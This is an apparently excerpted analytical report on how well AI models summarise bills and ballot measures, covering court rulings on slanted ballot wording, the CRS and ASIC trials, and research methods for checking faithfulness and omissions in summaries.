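The summary that reversed the exception for small landlords ought to fail everywhere. The one that left out the exception and the expiry date would probably fail in Missouri, where judges insisted that a summary mention the twelve-week limit. The Ohio court also treats an omission as a defect if it affects the fairness or accuracy of the text, but it accepted several omissions from the redistricting summary for the sake of brevity.

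Ohio's rule makes accuracy a nearly complete defence against a charge of slant, which is a mistake. Justice Donnelly showed why in his dissent by listing true facts about his colleagues, including that three of the four in the majority had earlier voted to uphold district maps that the court struck down as unconstitutional. He then pointed out that his list, though accurate, was meant to make readers think badly of their decision. The ballot text did the same thing by mentioning that "nearly three-quarters" of voters had approved the existing rules. The figure was correct, but it described how popular the existing rules had been rather than what the new ones would do.

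Judges have a decent reason to be lenient, since the law assigns the drafting to elected officials or a board, and a court that corrected every phrase would be taking over their job. That is why the Ohio majority refused to dictate replacement wording, though Missouri's judges wrote their own. A company reviewing its model's summaries doesn't have this reason for leniency. It can ask whether a better sentence exists, which courts in Utah and Arizona expressly decline to do, and it may find wording too slanted to publish even if a court would uphold it.

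The official standard also doesn't predict the result very well. Arizona's law requires impartiality and the council won, while Utah's constitution doesn't mention fairness and the legislature lost. The summary's wording and the judges mattered more. Ohio's court divided by party, which should worry anyone who plans to treat a single panel's verdict as the correct answer. But party doesn't explain everything. Republican governors had appointed all of Arizona's justices (Alabama Public Radio, 2024), and the court still split over the phrase "unborn human being". Utah's Republican appointees also ruled against a Republican legislature.

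### Are the source's own words a safe choice?

Copying the law's words worked for the council in Arizona, and Missouri's judges preferred the measure's "gender transition" to the secretary's "sex-change". But a copied word can mislead when taken out of context. The word "ensure" in the Missouri summary came from the measure, which lets legislators pass laws "to ensure the health and safety" of pregnant women, but the summary did not mention those laws.

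A measure's text can also misstate its effects. Ohio's amendment barred most challenges to a redistricting plan in "any court", and the board repeated those words. A state can't stop federal courts from hearing claims under federal law, and the board didn't dispute this. The judges still allowed the phrase because the board's task was to describe the amendment, not its effect on federal courts. The summary was faithful, but a voter who believed it would have been misinformed. Adding "under state law" would have fixed most of the problem.

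Sponsors also choose words to win support, and the Ohio court's majority was right that the amendment's promise to "ban partisan gerrymandering" didn't bind the board. But the majority was wrong to let the board replace the sponsors' description with the opponents'.

Timmer noted that among the arguments published in the Arizona pamphlet, only those against the initiative used terms like "human being" and "unborn child". Reviewers can apply a similar test before copying a term by collecting statements from both sides and checking who uses it. "Fetus" also does poorly on this test, given what the parties agreed about who uses it. The state's attorney general had suggested "pregnancy", but the majority declined to consider it because the group had barely argued for it. A summary could avoid both sides' terms by saying "Current law prohibits most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy, except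 in a medical emergency".

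## Trials of AI summaries in legislatures and public bodies

A few public bodies have tested language models' summaries before anyone had to rely on them, whereas courts examine a ballot summary after someone has complained about it. The graders in these trials often write summaries themselves, so they know what their office would publish. But agencies tend to announce a headline figure with little explanation of how they got it, and AI companies replace the tested models within a year or two.

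### The first tests at CRS

According to the Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023), a series of updates on AI in Congress, the Library of Congress's LC Labs team was experimenting in October 2023 with summaries generated from bill data. Three months later, Politico offered AI bill summaries to subscribers of its professional service. CRS checked some examples, and its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that they "did not pass the test", as FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* reports.

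At the same hearing, Newlen said CRS was looking at five models to help with its own summaries. He hoped to start using them soon so that staff could spend less time on summaries and more on analysis, "which is the really hard work", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). Summarising bills turned out to be harder than he had implied. The committee twice urged the Library that year to prioritise using models for summaries, and the second time it also asked CRS to consider other technical approaches in the meantime.

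### Fewer than 90 summaries passed

Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, described its trial of AI bill summaries to the House committee on 25 June 2026. CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). First Branch Forecast, which also draws on her written testimony, adds that CRS employees judged whether each of 3,000 summaries was fit to publish, which at a pass rate below 3% means fewer than 90 passed.

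Six models summarising 1,000 bills each would have produced 6,000 summaries, so not every model can have summarised every bill. Each may have had 500 bills, or some may have had far more than others. An average across six models can be low even if one of them did well. If nearly all the acceptable summaries came from one model that summarised 500 bills, its pass rate would have been as high as 18%, and the other five would have failed almost every time. Earlier in 2026, Newlen, by then the acting Librarian of Congress, had described the tests as "some models successful, some not", according to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions* (2026). That would be an odd description of six models that all failed about 97% of the time, though he may have had a looser standard in mind.

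The dates are also unclear. FedScoop reports that the tests took place over two years. First Branch Forecast reports that CRS used products released over the last two years. But it also reports that Donfried's written testimony dates the tests to fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. Written testimony is usually more careful than an answer at a hearing. If the written date is right, even the newest model in the trial was almost 21 months old when Donfried spoke. CRS also used the free versions of popular products, and companies often keep their best models for paying customers.

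The 3% figure therefore measures free products from 2024. It is good evidence that CRS would have made a serious mistake by publishing those products' summaries unedited, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often a model from late 2026 would pass. FedScoop describes lawmakers as "stunned" by the result, and Representative Julie Johnson sensibly warned against "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy.

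Even as a record of past performance, the figure is hard to interpret. CRS doesn't appear to have published its scoring guide or the results for each of the four criteria. A summary that reverses an exception and one that runs 20 words over the limit might both have failed, although an editor could fix the second in a minute. It is also unclear what instructions the models received. If CRS gave them only a bill and a request to summarise it, many summaries would have failed for breaking rules that weren't in the prompt.

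A pass rate also can't show whether a model would save time. Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a summary. If checking and correcting a model's draft takes 25 minutes, the model saves more than half the analyst's time, even if no draft is good enough to publish unedited. If it takes 70 minutes, the model wastes time, even if some drafts are perfect, because the analyst has to check those too. Since Newlen's original aim was to free up staff time, CRS should have recorded how long the corrections took.

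### Summarising the change to existing law

Donfried offered one explanation for the poor results. She told the committee that bill summaries are more complicated than they look because they have to cover both what a bill does and how it would change existing law.

A model given only the text of H.R. 1078, the bill on eviction notices, can repeat the instruction to strike a subsection, which is faithful but useless to most readers. It can also rely on what it learned about the CARES Act in training, which may be wrong or out of date, or it can guess. None of these would reliably produce a summary that CRS could publish, even if the model writes well.

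It is unclear from accounts of the hearing whether CRS gave the models the laws that the bills would amend. If it didn't, part of the 97% failure rate reflects missing documents. The House Clerk's Comparative Print Suite could help supply them. According to the Committee on House Administration, it shows a bill's changes in the context of current law. A fairer test would give each model both the bill and this comparison.

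Even then, a model would sometimes need the case law too, as it would to match the CRS summary of H.R. 1078.

### Using AI elsewhere in the process

After the trial, CRS looked for other ways to use AI for summaries. "Maybe AI can't help us produce a bill summary out of the gate," Donfried said in an exchange published by the Committee on House Administration. She gave the example of a tool that would identify bills heading to the floor so that analysts could work on those first. According to First Branch Forecast, she listed seven uses of AI in her written testimony that together should significantly increase the number of summaries current staff can write.

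This approach is cautious and mostly reasonable. If a tool wrongly predicts that a bill won't reach the floor, the summary of that bill may come late, but readers don't get a false account of what the bill does. Still, predicting floor business is a modest use of a language model, since the majority leader announces much of it. A simple program that reads the announcements might work as well, and its mistakes would be easier to trace.

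Better matching of similar bills could help more. Since 2011, CRS has been developing software called the Text Analysis Program to find similar text in different bills, including bills from earlier Congresses. Members often reintroduce bills that failed, so an analyst could start from the earlier summary. The analyst would still have to check what had changed in the bill and in the law it amends, because the same words can have a different effect a few years later.

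Some delays have nothing to do with writing, so a better model wouldn't fix them. First Branch Forecast complains that CRS sometimes waits for the Government Publishing Office to release a document that a committee has already posted, which can hold up work by hours or even weeks. CRS published 5,407 bill summaries in fiscal 2025, according to the Library of Congress (2026), about 1,100 fewer than reported for the year before. The drop may reflect how many bills moved through Congress, but it gives little reason to think that CRS is catching up.

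In fiscal 2025, CRS gave its staff a tool that summarises public comments on proposed regulations and assesses their sentiment. This seems less risky than publishing a bill summary, because an analyst can check the original comments before using the tool's summary. But errors that consistently favoured one side could still mislead the analyst. If the tool often marked sarcastic criticism as support, for example, the analyst could tell Congress that a regulation was more popular than it was.

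### Does CRS need its own model?

The Library has asked Congress for $5.4 million a year for an AI platform, a secure system where staff could train and test models on the Library's own data. CRS's share would be $1.6 million, mainly to hire five data scientists. FedScoop reports that Newlen told senators the Library needs a controlled environment to use confidential data and train AI on its "unique data types". Donfried said CRS could train a model on legislative data if Congress funds the platform, and later use it to produce bill summaries.

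Confidentiality is a strong reason to use a secure system when CRS answers private questions from members of Congress, but a much weaker one for bill summaries, because the bills, the laws they amend and thousands of past CRS summaries are already public. CRS could test commercial models on these documents without waiting for the secure system. Its own system would have other advantages, such as letting CRS keep using the same version of a model while it checks the results.

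Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, argues against buying custom models through contracts that take years, because the models will be out of date before anyone uses them. Aubrey Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. She proposes a much smaller fund, with $100,000 for CRS, to compare at least two products in tests led by the staff who know the work. Such tests are the better place to start for bill summaries. If a commercial product with good instructions and the right legal texts already summarizes bills well, CRS won't need to train its own model. If all the products fail in the same way, CRS will know what its own model has to do better.

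### How accurate is accurate enough?

Wilson also reports that Newlen told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that CRS can't accept a single hallucination (a statement made up by a model) or a single bad citation. Wilson objects that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", and that an expensive platform will sit unused if CRS insists on that standard.

Human analysts can't meet that standard either. A fairer requirement would be that, after review, summaries written with a model's help contain serious errors no more often than summaries analysts write alone. To apply it, CRS would first have to measure its own error rate.

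It is harder to decide whether to use unreviewed summaries for the thousands of bills that have no summary or get one late. First Branch Forecast argues that CRS should give Congress the best analysis it can within its constraints and let staff draw their own conclusions. That works well for a list of similar bills, because a reader who doubts a match can open both bills and compare them. It works less well for an unreviewed summary, because readers would already need to know what the landlord bill says to notice that a summary had reversed its exception for small landlords.

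On the other hand, if Congress.gov has no summary of a bill, many people will ask a chatbot instead of reading the bill, and CRS won't have checked that answer either. A short AI summary might be a good compromise for bills that are unlikely to reach the floor, provided an analyst checks who the bill covers, what it changes and when the changes take effect. CRS would need to label it clearly so that readers didn't mistake it for a fully reviewed summary.

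### The Australian regulator's trial

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, had commissioned a smaller but better-designed trial in early 2024. In a statement quoted by interest.co.nz, ASIC says it hired Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to run the trial between 15 January and 16 February. The trial used AI to summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms.

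The team compared several models and chose Llama2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It then had the model summarise five submissions, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The instructions asked for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation. Riotact (2024) reports that ASIC staff did the same task with the same instructions.

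Reviewers then marked the summaries without knowing which ones a person had written. The human summaries scored 81% overall and the model's 47%, according to Futurism. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that the model did worse on every criterion. Riotact lists incorrect information, a lack of nuance, misplaced context and overlooked emphases among the model's faults.

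According to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*, ASIC also concluded that AI summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check their facts or because the original document presented the information better. This is the 70-minute case from the earlier example, in which using the draft takes more time than it saves.

The ASIC trial had two advantages over the one at CRS. It included human summaries, and reviewers marked blind, so they couldn't be harsher on a summary because they knew a machine had written it. Even staff who knew the subject averaged only 81%, and they could have done so without writing a single perfect summary. If ASIC had passed or failed each summary, as CRS did, the staff might have had a low pass rate too. Because the model's 47% is also an average mark rather than a pass rate, it doesn't mean that the model did about 16 times better than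 the models at CRS.

Five submissions is a very small sample, however, and one long or badly organised document could have moved the averages considerably. The number is also uncertain. FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reports that Graham Jefferson, an ASIC official who helped oversee the trial, told senators the team had run around 50 submissions through the model. Perhaps reviewers marked only five of them, but the reports don't explain the difference. The team also tested only one model on one task, and that model is now about three years old.

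The trial is far too little evidence for Futurism's conclusion that it was unclear whether most organisations would find any practical use for such models. ASIC's more modest claim, that the findings supported using AI to "augment and not replace human tasks", also went beyond the evidence, because the trial compared people's work with a model's and never tested people working with a model. Staff who started from the model's draft might have scored above 81%, or they might have missed its errors and done worse.

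### What the next CRS test should measure

CRS and the Library's technology office plan to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Legis1 describes this as a 12-month evaluation, so full results are unlikely before autumn 2027. By then, the companies will probably have replaced some of the versions that CRS tested first. CRS should therefore keep the bills, instructions and marking guide it uses, so it can quickly repeat the test on new versions.

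It isn't clear whether the tasks will include bill summaries. If they do, CRS could learn more than it did from the first trial by having each of the five tools and an analyst summarise the same 200 bills. That would produce 1,200 summaries to read, compared with 3,000 last time, and CRS could compare the tools with one another and with a person. Reviewers should mark the summaries blind and record why any summary failed and how long it took to correct.

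Some of these tools can search the web, and CRS publishes its summaries on Congress.gov. If CRS tests the tools on older bills, one could find the official summary and reword it, and its good score would not show that it can summarise a bill on its own. CRS should use newly introduced bills that nobody has summarised yet, or switch off web access and supply the relevant laws itself. A tool that searches the web might also repeat language from a sponsor's press release, so reviewers should check which sources it used.

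### The Commons Library's rule on AI

The House of Commons Library has published a statement on AI that also covers POST, parliament's science office. According to the statement, people research, draft and review all of the two offices' work, and sometimes use AI tools to find information, refine drafts or improve accessibility. The offices remain "wholly responsible" for everything they publish.

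The statement clearly assigns responsibility and leaves the choice of what to include to people, although it contains no evidence about how well the tools work.

The permitted uses can still affect that choice. A tool that finds information influences what the author reads, and so what the author can include. Refining a draft can change its meaning. Suppose a researcher writes, "Landlords with fewer than five units must still give 30 days' notice," and asks a tool to shorten it. The tool might return, "Small landlords are exempt," which a reader could easily take to mean that small landlords don't have to give any notice. The published sentence would be misleading even though the researcher chose to include the exception, as the policy requires. The policy would be more useful if it also had authors compare any AI-edited sentence with both their own version and the bill.

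Other legislatures have gone further in using AI. *Representative Bodies in the AI Era* (Harris and Wilson, 2024) includes projects in Argentina, Brazil, Estonia, Finland, India, Italy, Singapore, Taiwan and the European Parliament. The survey ranges from speech recognition to predictive modelling, so a given project may not involve summaries. A parliament's adoption of a tool also doesn't show that the tool is accurate.

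### Summaries made in members' offices

Members of Congress can get bill summaries without waiting for CRS. At the June 2026 hearing, committee chairman Bryan Steil praised a tool built by the staff of Representative Keith Self. It summarises introduced bills, sets out parliamentary considerations, recommends floor strategies and drafts a statement of a regulation's likely impact. Running the analysis costs less than a dollar, according to Steil's opening remarks, published by the Committee on House Administration.

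At that price, analysing all 5,407 bill texts that CRS summarised in fiscal 2025 would cost less than $5,500. Nearly all of the cost of a reliable summary would now come from checking it rather than generating the text. Steil mentioned no accuracy test in his remarks, although the House's 2024 AI guidelines call for thorough testing before anyone uses a tool.

A member's office is legitimately partisan, so its summaries don't have to meet CRS's standard of neutrality. They still have to be faithful, since a member who relies on a false summary may vote for something they oppose. There is an extra risk when a model is asked to summarize a bill and recommend how to fight it in the same request, because it may slant the summary against the bill. A simple precaution would be to have it write the summary first, in a separate request that doesn't mention strategy or the member's party.

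Some offices also skip basic proofreading. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted a summary of one of her amendments to the House Rules Committee with the phrase "Claude responded" still in it. The day before the hearing, Luna responded to the discovery by saying that "most staff" use AI, FedScoop reports.

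## Testing whether a model's summary is faithful

Checking each claim in a summary shows which statements are wrong, which a pass rate like the one from the CRS trial doesn't. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested many thousands of machine-written summaries and published much more about their methods than CRS or ASIC did. Most of these researchers used news articles or court cases, though, so their figures are only a rough guide to how well models summarise bills.

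### Split, search, judge

Suppose a model produces this summary of the invented landlord bill:

> The bill amends the Rental Housing Act so that landlords must give 10 days' notice, instead of 30, before evicting a tenant for unpaid rent. Landlords with fewer than five units must still give 30 days. The change takes effect on 1 January.

The checker first splits it into single claims:

1. The bill amends the Rental Housing Act.
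2. The bill reduces the notice required before eviction from 30 days to 10.
3. The reduction applies to evictions for unpaid rent.
4. Landlords with fewer than five units must still give 30 days' notice.
5. The reduction takes effect on 1 January.

Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "the change" becomes "the reduction". *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to a model for this step. The model must replace pronouns, keep every number, hedge and attribution, and add nothing from its own knowledge. It must also repeat the context of a list in each item. In Utah's ballot title, this rule would have attached the misleading word "strengthen" to both items.

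Xia and colleagues do not split complete sentences. By their method, the summary above has one faulty sentence out of three, while the finer split gives one faulty claim out of five. Scores for two models are therefore comparable only if the checker split both sets of summaries the same way.

Next, the checker finds the passage relevant to each claim. Subsection (a) settles the second claim and subsection (b) the fourth. A claim that something is missing takes more work to check, because no single passage can confirm that "the bill has no exceptions". The instructions for *AI-Voyager* (2026), a tool that helps the public read bills about AI, allow such a claim only if the checker has seen enough of the bill to establish that it is true.

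Finally, the checker labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent. Here the third claim is absent, since the bill never mentions unpaid rent. A model could easily have taken the idea from the real CARES Act rule, which most courts apply only to unpaid rent. An editor can usually correct a contradicted claim from the passage that contradicts it, but has to find another source for an absent claim or delete it.

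### Precision and coverage

Two fractions summarise the result. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that are supported. Coverage, which researchers often call recall, is the share of the bill's key provisions that the summary mentions.

Four of the five claims are supported, so precision is 4/5, or 0.80. The landlord bill has four key provisions: the shorter notice, the exception for small landlords, the start date and the expiry date. The summary mentions the first three, so coverage is 3/4, or 0.75.

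Deleting "for unpaid rent" raises precision to 1.00, but coverage stays at 0.75 and readers will still think the change is permanent. The four earlier summaries of the same bill show how much the two scores can differ.

| Summary | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Careful version | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| "Strips renters" | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Exception reversed | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
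| Exception and expiry date missing | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The last summary gets full marks for precision because the two things it states are true. The summary that reverses the exception gets full marks for coverage because it mentions every provision. Neither score reflects the loaded wording of "strips renters". A model whose omissions favour one side needs a separate test for slant.

Precision is also easy to inflate. If the model added five trivial but true claims to the faulty summary, such as that the bill has three subsections, precision would rise from 0.80 to 0.90 with the false claim still in place. A service should therefore count serious errors separately from average scores, and hold back any summary that contains one.

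Coverage depends on who decides which provisions are key. Two analysts should therefore list these provisions separately before they see any summary, then compare their lists.

### Mistakes that bills invite

Amending language causes some of the worst errors. Subsection (a) strikes "30 days" and inserts "10 days", and a model that confuses the two verbs will report a longer notice period instead of a shorter one. Killion explains that "this Act" can refer to the existing law when it appears inside quotation marks, because the quoted words would become part of that law, and to the bill when it appears outside them. A model that misses the difference could report that the whole existing law will expire when only the new provisions will.

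A summary that leaves out an exception doesn't always make a false claim. "The bill reduces notice to 10 days for every tenant" is false because it contradicts the exception in subsection (b). But many checkers will pass "The bill reduces notice to 10 days" because it matches subsection (a), even though most readers will understand both sentences the same way.

Changing one verb in a summary can change the legal meaning. According to Killion, "shall" generally introduces a requirement, "may" can leave room for discretion, and "may not" is a prohibition. Changing "the department may award grants" to "the department will award grants" therefore presents an optional action as certain. Similarly, a bill that authorises $10 million for a program usually leaves Congress to provide the money in a later law, so "the bill spends $10 million" is wrong.

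Bills often state a purpose, and models may report it as an effect. Suppose the landlord bill opened by stating that its purpose was to increase the supply of rental housing. A summary could faithfully say "The bill's stated purpose is to increase the supply of rental housing," but not "The bill increases the supply of rental housing," because none of its provisions does that directly. Killion notes that titles, headings and statements of purpose can help explain a provision but generally don't override its plain language.

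A model can also write a faithful summary of the wrong version of a text. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests the effect of using the wrong version in a related task, answering legal questions about Thai statutes. It gave 13 models the relevant sections, once in their current form and once in the version that applied to the question. Where a section had since been repealed, 58.4% of answers agreed with the court when the models had the right version and 53.9% when they had the current one. For amended sections, the wrong version lowered scores only where the amendment had changed the rule and not just its wording. The models cited the right sections either way, so a checker who looks only at section numbers won't notice that a model used the wrong version.

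### BillSum and the trouble with matching words

Researchers can test models on real bills with *BillSum*, a public dataset (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019). It pairs 22,218 congressional bills from 1993 to 2018 with their CRS summaries, and 1,237 California bills with summaries by the state's Legislative Counsel. Kornilova and Eidelman kept only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters and removed near-duplicates, which left about a fifth of all federal bills from those years. The dataset therefore excludes very short amending bills, such as H.R. 1078, the eviction notice bill, as well as very long bills, where omissions are probably most common.

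Kornilova and Eidelman scored their programs with ROUGE, a measure of how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, in this case the official one. This was a reasonable choice in 2019, when their programs worked by copying whole sentences from the bill. But shared words are weak evidence of truth. Suppose the reference contains this sentence:

> Landlords with fewer than five units must still give 30 days' notice.

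Replacing "fewer" with "more" makes the reference sentence false, yet 11 of the 12 words still match. "The present period continues to apply where an owner has four dwellings at most" is correct, even though it shares no words with the reference.

Later results on BillSum support this. The best of the 2019 programs scored 0.408 on single-word overlap, while the much more capable language models in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) scored only 0.309. Different length limits may explain part of the gap, but it would be odd to conclude that copied sentences make better summaries. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) notes that overlap measures in general correlate poorly with human judgements.

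The reference summary can also have faults. Kornilova and Eidelman reproduce part of H.R. 1680, a 2017 bill on centres that advise women in business. The bill capped grants at $250,000 a year but let the government exceed the cap for centres that had raised more than that amount from non-federal sources. The CRS summary, as they reproduce it, gives the cap without the exception. A model that included the exception would have written a more complete summary but scored no higher, since the extra words match nothing in the reference.

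BillSum also supplies the bills without the laws they amend, but California's official digests describe the existing law. One digest explains that existing law requires bicycles to have a red rear reflector at night, and that the bill would also allow a red light with a built-in reflector. A checker can compare the first statement with the statute and the second with the bill, which makes it much easier to catch a summary that presents an old rule as new.

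Developers still use the BillSum dataset, with better scoring. *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training of AI models, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score summaries of the dataset's 3,269 federal test bills for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and invented content. Claude uses the official summary as its reference, so it may not penalise a model for omitting something that CRS also omitted. The tested model may also have read the official summaries in training, because they have been public for years. For other legislatures, *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) lists similar collections, including one of European Union laws in 24 languages.

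### How faithful are recent summaries?

In February and March 2026, Xia and colleagues had the summarising tools built into three web browsers (Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet) each summarise 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared every sentence of the 41,331 summaries with the original article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome did worst, with 76.6%. Accuracy was about the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

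Xia and colleagues read 880 sentences closely and found mostly mild errors, either loose wording or added background that tended to be true. They estimate that fewer than 1% of all sentences contained a made-up claim. But loose wording matters more in a bill summary, where it can turn "may" into "shall".

An average of 83% of sentences supported may also be too low for a service that wants summaries with no unsupported sentences. The summaries in the close reading had about ten sentences each, so if errors fell at random, only about one summary in six would have none. Errors probably cluster in the worse summaries, so the real share of error-free summaries is likely higher.

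*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) measured what summaries left out, which Xia and colleagues had not done. It covered 100 American civil rights cases, most of them filed in 2025. The case files ranged from about 32,000 to about 512,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. Dou and colleagues compared 12 models' summaries with those legal experts had already written for a public website, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. The models' instructions included the checklist's definitions.

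The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 66.6% precision and 55.3% recall, so it missed nearly half of the checklist information that the experts included. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall. Precision here means agreement with the expert's summary. A true detail that the expert left out counts against the model, so the 66.6% doesn't mean that Gemini invented a third of its content.

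The pattern of omissions is more worrying than the average. Gemini nearly always got the filing date right but scored almost nothing on settlements, which appeared in only eight of the cases and usually near the end of the files. An expiry clause on the last page of a long bill is similarly rare and easy to miss. Part of the problem was that the models wrote too little. On the longest cases, experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the leading commercial models wrote 500 to 800. Recall rose by 28 points on average when models worked through the documents in pieces and filled in the checklist as they went, although mistakes from early pieces tended to remain at the end.

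All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should do better. But *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which compared human summaries with those of five models on five datasets, still found that human readers preferred the human summaries for faithfulness and informativeness. The models, which didn't rate their own summaries, also rated the human ones higher on both. Several of the AI summaries were as coherent and concise as the human ones, so clear writing is weak evidence that a summary is complete.

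Summaries of debates need an extra check, because a summary can report every argument correctly but attach one to the wrong proposal. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) maps which arguments support or oppose each proposal in the debate and in the summary, then compares the two maps. The paper tries this method on European Parliament debates as a proof of concept.

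A better-known study has much worse figures, but it tested AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, not their summaries of a supplied text. The assistants therefore had to find sources as well as report them correctly. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated the study, and the BBC led it. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters marked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. A test by the company Forum AI didn't cover summaries of a supplied text either. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the chatbots'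 answers about elections in that test contained a factual error.

### Can a model check the claims?

Checking thousands of summaries claim by claim takes people a long time, so most of these researchers used a language model as the judge, but its judgments also need testing.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, ran a test that closely resembles checking a bill summary. They gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. A quarter of the claims were true, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter contained something that the decision didn't mention. A language model wrote the false claims on request.

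The judges labelled between 81% and 97% of the claims correctly. They were good at spotting reversed outcomes and altered conditions, which are the court equivalents of a reversed amendment and a garbled exception, and got 96% and 97% of these right on average. They wrongly approved only 4.3% of all contradicted claims but 15.4% of absent ones. The choice of judge made an enormous difference. Llama 3.3 approved nearly half of the absent claims, and Gemini 3 Flash fewer than 4%. (Gemini had also helped to prepare the test, which may have given it an advantage.)

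False alarms also add up. On average, the seven judges rejected 2.2% of true claims. If those mistakes were independent, a flawless summary with ten claims would have about a one in five chance of a false alarm. A person would have to look at each false alarm, but that is still much quicker than checking every claim.

Some of the judges' mistakes are debatable. One decision referred to a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)", and the claim described it as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Demir and Canbaz count this as unsupported because the words appear nowhere in the decision, even though the description is legally accurate. Their rule would be too strict for bill summaries, because a judge that followed it would mark analysts down for explaining a cross-reference well. The judge's instructions should therefore state which other texts count as support.

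Only eight of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models. Using two or three different models as judges, and having a person review their disagreements, should therefore catch many errors that one model would miss.

Choosing what to compare the judges with is harder, because people make mistakes too. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries that people had each given a single verdict, faithful or unfaithful. One false sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but in two of the collections the human verdicts followed the average quality of the sentences more closely than the quality of the worst sentence, whichever of five models judged the sentences. The evidence from the other two was mixed. In the largest collection, 14% of the summaries that people had approved contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A reviewer checked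 27 of these sentences against the source and found 24 unfaithful. People who read quickly and give one verdict will often approve a summary that is only mostly accurate, so a service should ask its human reviewers for a verdict on each sentence or claim.

Models are also unreliable when they give a single overall mark. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), an automatic judge hardly distinguished between five systems, giving them between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, while people gave them between 3.98 and 4.42. However, in *CourtPressGER* (2025), which tested press releases about German court rulings, a judge's overall marks ranked ten versions of the summarising system in nearly the same order as human readers did. An overall mark may therefore help a service choose between products, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to publish a particular summary.

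Models seem to do better with narrow questions. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a model and a group of annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 522 summaries, such as whether the summary covered the customer's problem. The model's answers were closer to an expert's than the annotators' were on nearly every measure. GPT-5.5 also did well at labelling sentences for Xia and colleagues. It agreed with human labels 94% of the time, while two people who independently labelled some of the same sentences agreed with each other 87% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the model is the better checker, because the people settled their disagreements before their labels were compared with the model's. Since the articles supported most sentences, a judge that approved everything would also have agreed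 with people roughly 83% of the time.

A judge model may also give different verdicts on the same summary when run again, according to *Rating Roulette* (2025). Taking the majority of three runs raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an older model, only from 59% to 61%, where guessing would score 50%. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested judges on hotel descriptions, found that some consistently report too many errors and others too few. Before relying on a judge, a service should therefore test it on a few hundred expert-labelled claims from its own bill summaries, and repeat the test whenever the judge changes.

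### Looking for what isn't there

Omissions are harder to check automatically because the summary contains no sentence to examine. Dou and colleagues collected 160 hours of human annotations to test their judges. In their tests, models scored up to 72.2 out of 100 when they extracted the checklist items from an expert's summary, but no more than 46.9 when they extracted them from the case documents. A service checking coverage of a new bill has no expert summary yet, so it faces the harder task of finding the items in the source text.

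*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes a test that changes the source while keeping the summary fixed. To check whether a summary includes the landlord bill's expiry date, a tester would replace "three years" with "five years" in subsection (c) and measure the probability a language model assigns to the summary before and after the change. The probability should fall if the summary mentions three years and barely change if it omits the expiry date.

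A test of this method used 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, in which one summary included a fact and the other left it out. With four small models, the method gave the higher omission score to the summary missing the fact 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best rival method. But merely rewording the source also changed the score, and after a correction for this, the method did little better than guessing, at 59% to 62%. It isn't ready for use on bills, and someone would still have to choose which facts to test.

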